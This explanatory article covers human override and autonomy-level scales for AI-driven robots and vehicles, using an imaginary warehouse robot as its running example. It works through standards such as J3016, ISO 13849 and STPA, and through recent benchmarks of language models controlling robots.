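# Autonomy levels and human override in AI systems that act in the physical world

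## How an AI-driven machine acts and where a person can intervene

Human override is any means by which a person blocks, changes, takes over or stops what a machine is doing. Examples include the red stop button on a factory robot and the steering wheel of a car that can drive itself. Engineers fitted machinery with stop buttons and manual controls long before AI existed. Neural networks now generate some or all of the motor commands in a growing number of robots, road vehicles and aircraft, and nobody can fully predict what such a network will output in a situation that its training did not cover.

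How much a person has to do depends on the machine's autonomy level, a grade for how a task is divided between the machine and a person. It also depends on the operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks the machine is approved for. A robot approved for an empty hall at night needs a different kind of supervision from the same robot in a crowded aisle at noon.

The example in this section is an imaginary but ordinary warehouse robot with wheels and one arm, weighing about 150 kg. It carries crates between shelves and packing tables at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, among people doing their own work. A vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, controls it. Most questions about override come up during the robot's working day.

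### The control loop

The robot works in a loop of four stages. In the sensing stage, cameras, a laser scanner and sensors in the wheels and joints measure the surroundings and the machine's own position. In the planning stage, software uses these measurements and the instruction ("take the crate on shelf 14 to packing table 3") to choose the next step, such as a path down the aisle or a reach towards the crate. The command stage converts that step into numbers for the motor controllers, such as a wheel speed, a joint angle or a gripping force. In the movement stage, the motors move the robot and perhaps the crate. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second until the task ends.

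The hardware and software behind these stages may be in different places. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, divides them into four layers: the sensors, motors and power supply; the operating system and the software that passes messages between components; the perception and planning algorithms; and the cloud services that deliver updates and pool data from many robots. According to the survey, failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. In the warehouse robot, a slow network connection might delay a position estimate. The planner would then compute a path from where the robot was a moment ago, and the motors would follow that path accurately into a shelf.

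A person can intervene in this loop at five points. The first is before the loop starts, when someone sets the task and limits on where the robot may go, how fast it may move, and how heavy a crate it may lift. Where a limit is enforced matters, because a speed limit in the motor controller holds whatever the model outputs, while one written only in the model's instructions holds only as long as the output conforms to it.

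Between planning and command, the system can ask a person for confirmation, a second, deliberate approval that the machine needs before it carries out a command. Designers usually want it for critical commands, those whose wrong execution could cause serious or irreversible harm. A vision-language-action model outputs a stream of small movements, and no one could approve each of them, so the confirmation has to apply to a larger action that a person can judge, such as "lift this crate over the aisle while someone is standing there".

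While the machine is moving, a person can also take over or stop it. In a takeover, which either the person or the machine can request, the person takes control and drives the base or guides the arm. Stopping requires less of the person, who only needs to see that something is wrong, not what the robot should do instead. When a person triggers an emergency stop, it overrides all other functions. The machine's own safety system can also trigger a protective stop, for instance when the laser scanner detects a leg in front of the wheels.

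The last chance to intervene comes after the machine has moved, when someone reviews the record of sensor measurements, software commands and human actions, then changes the limits, the software or the staff training before the next run. This review cannot undo an injury, but without it the same failure can recur on every robot of the same model.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper by researchers at Xspark AI and four universities, groups most of these possibilities under the term "governability". It defines this as whether authorised people or supervisory mechanisms can observe, constrain, interrupt, degrade, recover or transfer what the machine is doing. According to the paper, human intervention protects little when detection comes too late or when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. For example, a supervisor two floors away may not be able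 to reach a stop button on the robot's back in time.

### Why motion differs from output on a screen

A wrong answer from a chatbot stays on the screen until somebody reads it and acts on it, and that person is a check of sorts. A wrong movement has its effect at once. Worse, it goes on having an effect while a bystander notices it, understands it and reaches for the button. The distance a machine covers between the moment a danger becomes visible and standstill is roughly

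d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the time until the brakes engage and a the deceleration. Suppose that a worker needs one second to react and that the warehouse robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², a value chosen here for illustration. At full speed the robot covers 1.5 metres before braking starts and another 0.75 metres while it slows, 2.25 metres in all. At half speed the total is about 0.94 metres. Quicker reactions shorten only the first term, while a lower speed limit shortens both, and the square makes the braking term shrink fastest. This is one reason to treat the limits set beforehand as part of override, and not as a mere matter of configuration.

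The effect of a command also depends on the physical surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes this as an "action-consequence gap", and because of it, the command alone is not enough to judge whether it is admissible. For example, "close the gripper" is harmless around a crate handle but harmful around a finger. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about chatbot filters, which look for harmful language. An instruction without a single harmful word can lead to a dangerous movement, and a check on text does not establish whether the movement is safe given the robot's joints, its load and the people nearby. They add that physical actions are typically irreversible, so they treat recovery from a failure as a separate property from resistance to failure.

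*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a machine may do harm by stopping while it is balancing, bearing a load or touching a person, whereas halting a program on a screen is nearly always harmless. In tests at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid collapses to the ground when it receives no commands. Real machines can also lose power without anyone choosing to cut it. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from Understanding Robots, recounts that some older robots from the manufacturer Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip flexed out of position over time.

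The warehouse robot stands on wheels and will not fall over when its motors lose power, but its arm could let a raised crate drop if the joints have no brakes. Brakes would hold the arm in position, which would keep a person pinned if the arm had just pressed them against a shelf.

### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

Engineers have established terms for such cases, many of which come from functional safety, the discipline behind the general standard IEC 61508 and the industrial robot standard ISO 10218. Feng and colleagues describe the discipline's aim as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults.

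A hazard is a potential source of harm. Hazards on the warehouse robot include the moving mass, a crate at head height, and the narrowing gap between arm and shelf. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone, and it causes an injury only through a chain of events, called a failure scenario.

A safety function is one whose failure raises the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person enters the zone in front of the robot. Choosing the shortest route to the packing table is not a safety function.

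A safe state is one in which the machine can remain without causing harm. For the warehouse robot, that may mean standing still at the side of the aisle with its brakes on and the crate lowered onto its platform. Reaching that state can require several seconds of controlled movement, so the machine may need working motors and software to become safe.

A single-point failure occurs when one part fails and control is lost because no other part does the same job. Suppose the robot relies only on its vision-language-action model and one front camera to stop for people. Dust on the lens could then disable this safety function, and the robot would show no sign of trouble until it hit someone.

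The usual remedy is an independent safety channel, made up of sensing, logic and actuation that can stop or limit the machine without relying on the AI that steers it. On the warehouse robot, a laser scanner could connect directly to a small safety controller that applies the brakes when anything enters the zone, whatever the neural network commands. The channel's independence needs checking, since parts that look redundant may share software, calibration or a power supply.

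### What does the steering

Most industrial robots at work today still follow a program that a person wrote or are operated remotely by a person. For this reason, a report by the research group Epoch AI on what autonomous robots can do leaves out the large majority of deployed industrial robots. A scripted arm repeats the same path, so an engineer can inspect that path, fence it off and know that the program will not send the arm elsewhere. However, the arm cannot adjust to a crate that is crooked.

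Vision-language-action models, which learn movements from demonstrations, can adapt when the crate is in a new position. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that somebody remotely operates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on those demonstrations. Because the developers do not write the movements down, an inspector cannot look up in the code what the robot will do. The range of these models has widened quickly. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented its first model to control an entire humanoid, whereas earlier versions had moved only the upper body for table-top tasks.

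General language models, such as those behind chatbots, were first used in robotics for planning. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022 in which a language model split a request such as cleaning up a spill into small steps. The newest models can also specify the movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can set the exact positions a gripper must pass through. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, compared Astra with a classical control program on a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder object-selection test, and the classical program in 30%. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements by their text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. This was a vendor's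 trial on one set-up, but it suggests that a model's success depends partly on how it is allowed to control the robot.

Berman and colleagues found the same dependence on a larger scale. They gave language models control of several robot bodies through different interfaces, from setting motor forces directly to instructing a ready-made movement policy. When the models had to move a simulated arm step by step, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, but the pair still did worse than that model alone, because the language model sometimes interfered with movements that would have worked. A person who intervenes can make the same mistake. Earlier language models lost most of the vision-language-action model's performance in this way, while the best recent ones recovered most of it.

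Speed is the other obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they paused the simulation between commands. According to Understanding Robots, Astra also has to pause for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot. At full speed, the machine in the warehouse would travel 4.5 metres during a three-second pause. For now, a workable design uses the language model to plan or write code, and leaves balance, motor control and braking to faster software on the robot itself.

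### Two results of November 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis used this arrangement in a test published on 25 November, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Nine language models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models wrote and ran code, and a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten household and light industrial tasks. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice.

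OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with success in 61 of 100 episodes, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of the toy piano, abacus, conveyor and navigation tasks, but in only 21 of the other 60. Every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package in every navigation episode. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

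Most of the failures were in grasping. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms, which a one-armed machine can't do. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis tested the models with a breakable dish. Seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke it at least once even though the instructions said it was fragile, so a warning in the instructions is evidently a weak control.

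The other result comes from a proof of concept for Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model to date, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced on 10 November. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids ran the model on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, citing DeepMind's announcement. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

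A 96% success rate is impressive for factory work, but it would still mean 20 failures in a shift of 500 attempts. It also doesn't measure safety. Some failures, such as a bracket in the wrong slot, are only a nuisance, and an attempt could count as a success even if the arm hit a colleague while delivering the bracket. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a completion rate lumps safe successes together with those achieved through unsafe behaviour. DeepMind did measure safety separately, and Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 43% with people nearby and by 33% with obstacles nearby. These figures are improvements over an earlier state and don't show how often a person was in danger.

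DeepMind also uses a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to supervise the robot's decisions, mainly to catch instructions that disguise a dangerous request. This filter is useful, but it would not by itself be an independent safety channel if it relied on the same cameras and network connection as the model it supervises. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, with some delay in processing commands. A warehouse robot controlled this way would need an onboard system that can brake when the connection drops.

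## How autonomy is graded

Several industries have their own scale of autonomy levels, and the scales measure different things. A higher level can mean that the machine makes more of the decisions or, on other scales, that nobody has to be ready to take over when the machine fails. Level 4 can therefore describe a computer that recommends an action and waits for a person to decide, or a taxi with no driver.

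### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known early scale comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance, and how much of that work a computer could do. Their ten levels, in the form in which later researchers usually cite them, are:

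1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
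9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

This scale grades autonomy by the consent a computer needs from a person and the information it gives them. Up to level 5, nothing happens without a person's consent, while at level 6 the action goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. No level covers a person who can stop a movement halfway, which is a serious gap when the computer controls a moving arm. The 1978 report did not present the levels as a design guide, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

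A single level for a whole task also hides how the work is divided between human and machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, an airport baggage scanner may gather and analyse images by itself while an officer decides which bag to open.

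Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do and can create new coordination work. Someone who supervises ten warehouse robots no longer steers any of them, but must track which one is waiting for an answer. The stages are still in use. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, applies a ten-point scale of this kind to farm robots, but only for the decision and action stages.

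### Road vehicles and the duty to step in

The best-known scale is the one for cars. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels depend on who does what in two jobs.

The first job is the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The second is the fallback, the response when something needed for driving fails or the vehicle leaves its operating domain. Either someone continues driving, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. An earlier edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving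 Automation Systems* (2016), treats these as distinct functions because a system that can drive may be unable to cope with its own failure.

At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards it performs the whole driving task. At Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operating domain, and at Level 5 it does so wherever a human could drive.

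The fallback separates Levels 2, 3 and 4. Suppose that a sensor fails on a motorway:

- At Level 2 the driver has to notice the problem and correct it, possibly without any warning. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, gives General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise as an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, which is why a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.
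- At Level 3 the system requests a takeover and, according to the SAE International text of 2016, continues driving for at least several seconds. The user then drives on or brings the car to a minimal risk condition. This assumes that someone who has stopped watching the road can take over in time.
- At Level 4 the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In the 2016 text's example, a driverless vehicle turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help.

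A Level 3 car may also sometimes pull over without help, but Wendling points out that it can't guarantee this, for instance when the failure occurs on a bridge without a shoulder. The 2021 text also gives a Level 3 example in which the user does not respond and the car stops in its lane. Stopping is better than driving on blindly, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

The same logic applies to remote operators. Wendling describes a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in the fleet's operations centre steers the vehicle around with a joystick, that is remote driving and the vehicle counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance and the vehicle counts as Level 4, although a bystander would see no difference.

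J3016 assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car might be at Level 2 on a country road and at Level 4 while it parks itself in a garage. The standard also defines roles by what is expected of the driver or system, so in ISO/SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The definitions may change, since ISO/SAE International list the 2021 text as due for revision.

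### Trains, ships and surgical robots

Other industries grade autonomy differently. Railways use grades of automation (GoA) from 0 to 4, and the International Maritime Organization has used four degrees for ships. For surgical robots, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels in 2017, numbered 0 to 5 like those for cars. The table sorts the grades by who has to act when the machine fails.

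| Scale | A person on the spot | A distant person | The machine itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles (J3016) | Levels 0–2: the driver, at any moment. Level 3: the user, after a request | Level 3, if the user is remote | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Trains | GoA 0–2: the driver. GoA 3: an attendant on board | GoA 4: control-centre staff, together with the system | GoA 4, together with the staff |
| Ships | Degrees 1 and 2: the crew on board | Degree 3: the remote operator | Degree 4 |
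| Surgical robots | Levels 0–3: the surgeon. Level 4: a supervising doctor | No separate level | Level 5 |

The same level number means different things for different kinds of machine. A Level 4 car has to drive without human help, while a Level 4 surgical robot still works under a doctor's supervision. This is because a car can usually park, but a robot that stops mid-surgery leaves a patient with an open wound, and someone has to finish the operation.

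For ships, the definition of degree 3 autonomy places the operator in another location and nobody on board, but it does not specify who acts when the link between the operator and the ship fails.

### Scales for robots in general

A general scale for robots is harder to design because tasks and surroundings vary so much. *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (ALFUS), a 2010 framework from the US standards institute NIST, uses three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and independence from people. A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided is more independent than one that searches a collapsed building with occasional help, but few people would call it more capable. ALFUS keeps these two judgements separate unless someone merges the axes into one score.

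*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a scale that runs from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly from a distance, to full autonomy. A robot's place on the scale depends on whether the person or the robot senses, plans and acts. This fits the control loop of the warehouse robot well, but it orders robots mainly by how much the person does.

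*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticises this scale, among others, as one-dimensional, and shows how the definition of autonomy can affect research. Suppose people hesitate to deal with a robot. Researchers who define autonomy as a lack of user control may conclude that people dislike losing control, while those who define it as a sophisticated mental faculty may conclude that people find the robot's intelligence threatening. The remedies would also differ, since a stop button might reassure people in the first case but do little in the second.

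### Two newer proposals

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on software agents from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates autonomy from ability. Its central claim is that developers deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy. A simple agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a highly capable one that has to consult its user before every action.

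The essay defines five levels by the user's role and illustrates them with an agent that helps research a report. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback on work the agent plans and carries out. An approver gives or withholds consent, and an observer watches.

Unlike most scales, this one gives some indication of where the override is. A collaborator can take control directly, whereas a consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over. That limit is reasonable when the agent is writing a report, but it suits machines poorly, because a robot holding up a crate can't always pause safely, and the person who pauses it may then need to move the arm by hand.

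The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, by which it means the capacity to act intentionally. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run for days without supervision and have little effect on anything. Similarly, in hardware, a robot vacuum cleaner that roams freely has more autonomy than a crane whose every lift needs approval, but the crane can do far more damage.

The other proposal grades the justification for trusting a robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, sets out six levels from T0, where no one has substantiated a claim of trustworthiness, to T5, where a managed process keeps the claim valid as the robot, its software and its surroundings change. A level takes account of five dimensions:

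- how well the robot performs the task;
- how much risk remains;
- how dependable the hardware, control and fallback are;
- how strong the evidence is;
- how well people govern the robot in use.

A system's overall level cannot exceed the level of its least well-supported safety-critical dimension. A robot with an impressive general-purpose model may stay at T1 or T2 because its monitoring is poor. An industrial system can justify a T4 claim after extensive validation in a tightly limited domain. The level can fall if the evidence expires or an incident remains unresolved.

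The paper's example for T3 is a warehouse robot that performs specified pick-and-place tasks with validated workspaces, loads and types of object. If the robot gets a new gripper or is moved to a public street, the T3 claim no longer holds automatically. This is a useful correction to autonomy scales, on which a machine can earn a high grade for acting alone even if it performs badly.

The T scale still takes independence into account. A T3 robot may rely on timely human fallback, while a T4 robot has to handle a defined set of foreseeable failures without an immediate human response, which is close to the difference between SAE Levels 3 and 4. The paper leaves numerical thresholds to future standards for each field. Until those exist, two assessors could assign the same robot different levels. The paper does not present the scale as a certification scheme.

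### Marketing names and legal duties

Critics of levels often point to advertising. In the car industry, for example, suppliers began to use "Level 2-Plus" for systems that do more than ordinary Level 2 systems but do not reach Level 3. Wendling rejected the term in 2021, saying "There are no in-betweens!", because the person in the driver's seat either may stop watching the road or must keep watching it. She conceded that marketers would play games with names, but expected that a company passing off a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face liability and be caught by competitors. ISO/SAE International also list "autonomous", "self-driving" and "robotic" among their deprecated terms.

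Marketers still use the term "Level 2+". S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) treats it as an established product category and mentions that some people now write "L2++". The plus sign does not change the driver's duty, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the driver can pay a little less attention.

The best argument for levels is that laws have to draw a line somewhere, and a fairly crude grade can provide one. According to S&P Global, the driver remains responsible at Level 2, while the manufacturer is liable when a system at Level 3 or above is active. China has also written a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

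J3016 suits this purpose because its roles are expected roles. A court can therefore decide who was driving without having to establish how attentive the driver was at each moment, which would be very difficult. Legislators and regulators, not J3016 itself, attach legal duties to the levels. The 2016 edition describes its guiding principle as descriptive rather than normative.

Those duties influence what manufacturers build. S&P Global reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its system from the revised S-Class and EQS, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved motorways. Liability is one reason for the retreat, along with high cost, weak demand and slow regulation.

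Even so, the same companies now sell advanced systems that steer and change lanes while the driver remains responsible. A Level 2 car may have better sensors and software than an older Level 3 car. The level shows who bears the risk and is a poor guide to how well the car drives.

### What the level leaves out about override

A legal line between driver and manufacturer does not determine what controls a vehicle has. Under the 2016 text from SAE International, the designers of a Level 4 or 5 vehicle may let a user take over, or may prevent it to reduce the risk of a crash. One Level 4 vehicle can therefore have a steering wheel and pedals while another has neither, which gives their passengers very different means of override.

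J3016 also does not grade automatic emergency braking, because such systems intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. This makes sense in a classification of driving roles, but it means that a Level 2 car with excellent emergency braking has the same level as one with none. By the same reasoning, the laser scanner and safety controller that stop the warehouse robot in front of a person would not raise its grade, although they may be the parts that matter most for that person's safety.

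Medical researchers have proposed reporting more than one grade. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends four linked descriptions: the robot's own sensing, planning and movement; the advice the AI may give; how much of the work proceeds without a person's steady involvement; and which people set the goals, approve risky steps, can override the system and answer for the result. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of robots that help people through social interaction, also examines autonomy function by function, to find out which kinds of sensing and action developers usually automate.

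### Grading the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot shows how much difference this makes. The grades below use Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and assumptions about how a typical site might run the robot.

| Function | Division of work | Level | Who acts when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The robot chooses and follows a path, and reports its position on request | 8 | The safety controller brakes, then a worker clears the aisle |
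| Grasping | The robot picks up crates within its weight limit and reports each one | 7 | A worker guides the arm or removes the crate |
| Choosing the task | The robot recommends the next crate and a supervisor chooses | 4 | The supervisor picks another job |
| Restarting after a fault | A technician inspects the robot and restarts it | 1 | The technician keeps it switched off |

Even these rows are simplified. If the robot needs confirmation before it lifts a crate over an aisle where someone is standing, grasping drops to level 5 for that lift. The level of autonomy in restarting also varies by stage, since the robot may collect and analyse its own fault data before the technician decides anything.

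The average of the four grades is (8 + 7 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 5. At level 5, a machine acts once a person has approved its recommendation, but none of the four functions normally works that way. The average is also dubious because the levels are ranks, and there is no reason to think the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 7 to 8.

A second robot could have two of the grades exchanged. A remote operator would drive it (level 1), but it would restart itself after a fault and report this only on request (level 8). Its average would also be 5, and its highest and lowest grades would match the first robot's, so no simple way of reducing the four grades to one would distinguish the two robots.

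Yet the two robots endanger different people. The first could hit someone in an aisle while nobody is supervising its driving, so it needs a low speed limit and a reliable protective stop. The second could start moving while a technician has a hand inside the arm, so it needs a lock that keeps the power off until the technician has finished. A scanner that monitors the floor in front of the wheels would not protect the technician.

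The rule from *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would be more cautious than averaging. If nobody had shown that the second robot's automatic restart was safe, excellent evidence about its grasping could not raise its overall T level. A site manager still could not tell from the T level which function had limited it.

The practical effect of a grade also depends on who is in the building. With restarting at level 1, a robot that faults during the day waits several minutes for a technician to walk over. If the night shift has no technician, a robot that faults at two in the morning blocks the aisle until one comes to work.

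## Building a risk map before deployment

A risk map lists the ways a machine could fail, with the severity and likelihood of each failure scenario and the control meant to prevent it. A team needs one because an autonomy level indicates who has to act when a machine fails, but not which failures to expect. To build the map, the team defines the operating domain, lists the hazards, writes the scenarios, scores them and assigns a control to each. It then scores the remaining risk and decides whether to deploy.

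### Fixing the limits of use

The team first writes down where, when and around whom the machine will work. For the warehouse robot, much of the vocabulary comes from ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, whose current edition covers autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). The arm falls under ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.

TÜV Rheinland's guide to the previous edition, *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), explains how the standard limits a truck's speed based on the clearance around it. A truck with more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and ahead may drive at its rated speed while its person detection is active. If the detection is muted, the limit drops to 0.3 m/s and the floor needs markings or extra warnings. The lower limit for normal indoor conditions is 5 °C, so a robot for a frozen-food store needs an additional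 assessment.

The limits also have to cover foreseeable misuse. People will ride on the platform or stack crates in front of the scanner, and they may tape over a scanner that stops the robot too often. The taping is partly the designer's problem. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) from DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

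### Finding the failure scenarios

Annex B of ISO 3691-4 has a table of hazards and their possible consequences, which the warehouse team can use to check its own list of hazards. Working out how each hazard could injure someone is harder. Engineers use four main methods for this, and each starts from different information.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, analysts write down how it can fail, what causes the failure and what happens next. Many teams then rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number, which they use to rank the failures. A dirty scanner window might score 8 × 5 × 7 = 280. FMEA covers hardware thoroughly, but it usually treats one failure at a time, and many of the failures it lists could never hurt anyone.

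A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The top event might be "the robot hits a person". Below it, an AND gate joins two conditions: the robot is moving towards someone, and nothing stops it. The second condition holds if the scanner does not detect the person, the safety controller does not react or the brakes do not grip, so an OR gate joins these three faults. The analysts then find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. Since a working robot is often moving towards someone, each of the three faults is a single-point failure. If the analysts know the parts' failure rates, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the top event.

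In practice, both methods look mainly for things that break. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed. The sensors on its landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software took these signals for a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Thomas (2018) describes a similar case with people on board, the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw in September 1993. The software permitted braking only if it detected a landing. It did this by sensing either a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut or wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The reverse thrusters stayed off for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre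 runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from commands instead of parts. Its main text is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and John Thomas. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. The analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands and work out how each could come about. The control structure shows who or what commands whom, from managers and human operators down to motors. In the third step, the analysts examine every command in four ways. For the warehouse robot's command to open the gripper, they might find:

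- Withheld: the crate is on the table, but the gripper holds on and drags it off again.
- Given when unsafe: the gripper opens over a person's feet.
- Mistimed: the gripper opens before the table supports the crate.
- Stopped too soon: one finger releases and the crate swings from the other.

Each finding becomes a constraint on the design, such as "the gripper must not open until the force sensor shows that the table supports the crate". *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a medical robot and argues that it can reveal hazards that reliability methods would miss, because it covers unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. STPA also suits human override, since "stop" and "take over" are commands too, and a person can give them too late. STPA itself yields no scores. Berger's *STPA Guide* for the Finnish research centre VTT applies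 the method step by step to an autonomous work machine and also covers the risk priority number.

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, deals with harm that occurs without a fault. Analysts start with a description of what the function should do and what its sensors and algorithms cannot do. They then look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual load on a lorry, that turn such a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They list these conditions, with a design change or a narrower operating domain for each, and produce a test plan. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The tests are meant to find unknown hazardous scenarios so that engineers can address them.

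Learned models create many hazards that occur without any hardware failure. Suppose a worker in dark overalls crouches behind a stack of boxes and the robot's model classifies the scene as an empty aisle. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the hardware would miss this hazard because the camera, computer and network all work.

### From a score to a required reliability

ISO 13849 scores each hazard with three yes-or-no judgements. DGUV explains them in its guide to the current edition:

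- **Severity:** S1 is a slight, normally reversible injury, and S2 is a serious one, including death. A related technical report draws the line at two days off work.
- **Exposure:** F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or if they spend more than one twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise it is F1.
- **Avoidability:** P1 means that a person can escape under certain conditions, and P2 that escape is hardly possible.

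A decision tree called the risk graph converts the three judgements into a required performance level from a to e. IFA (2017), a report from DGUV's research institute, gives the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level.

| Required level | Scores that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | S1-F1-P1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | S1-F1-P2 or S1-F2-P1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
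| c | S1-F2-P2 or S2-F1-P1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | S2-F1-P2 or S2-F2-P1 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | S2-F2-P2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A dangerous failure here is one that prevents the safety function from working. It injures someone only if a person needs the function before anybody notices the failure. Engineers add the dangerous failure rates of the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes to get the rate for the whole function. They must also meet requirements for software and design errors, which this rate does not include.

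A worker crossing the robot's aisle could break an ankle. That injury means more than two days off work, so the severity is S2. If ten workers each cross once an hour, somebody crosses every six minutes on average. Assessors must count everyone's crossings together, so the exposure is F2.

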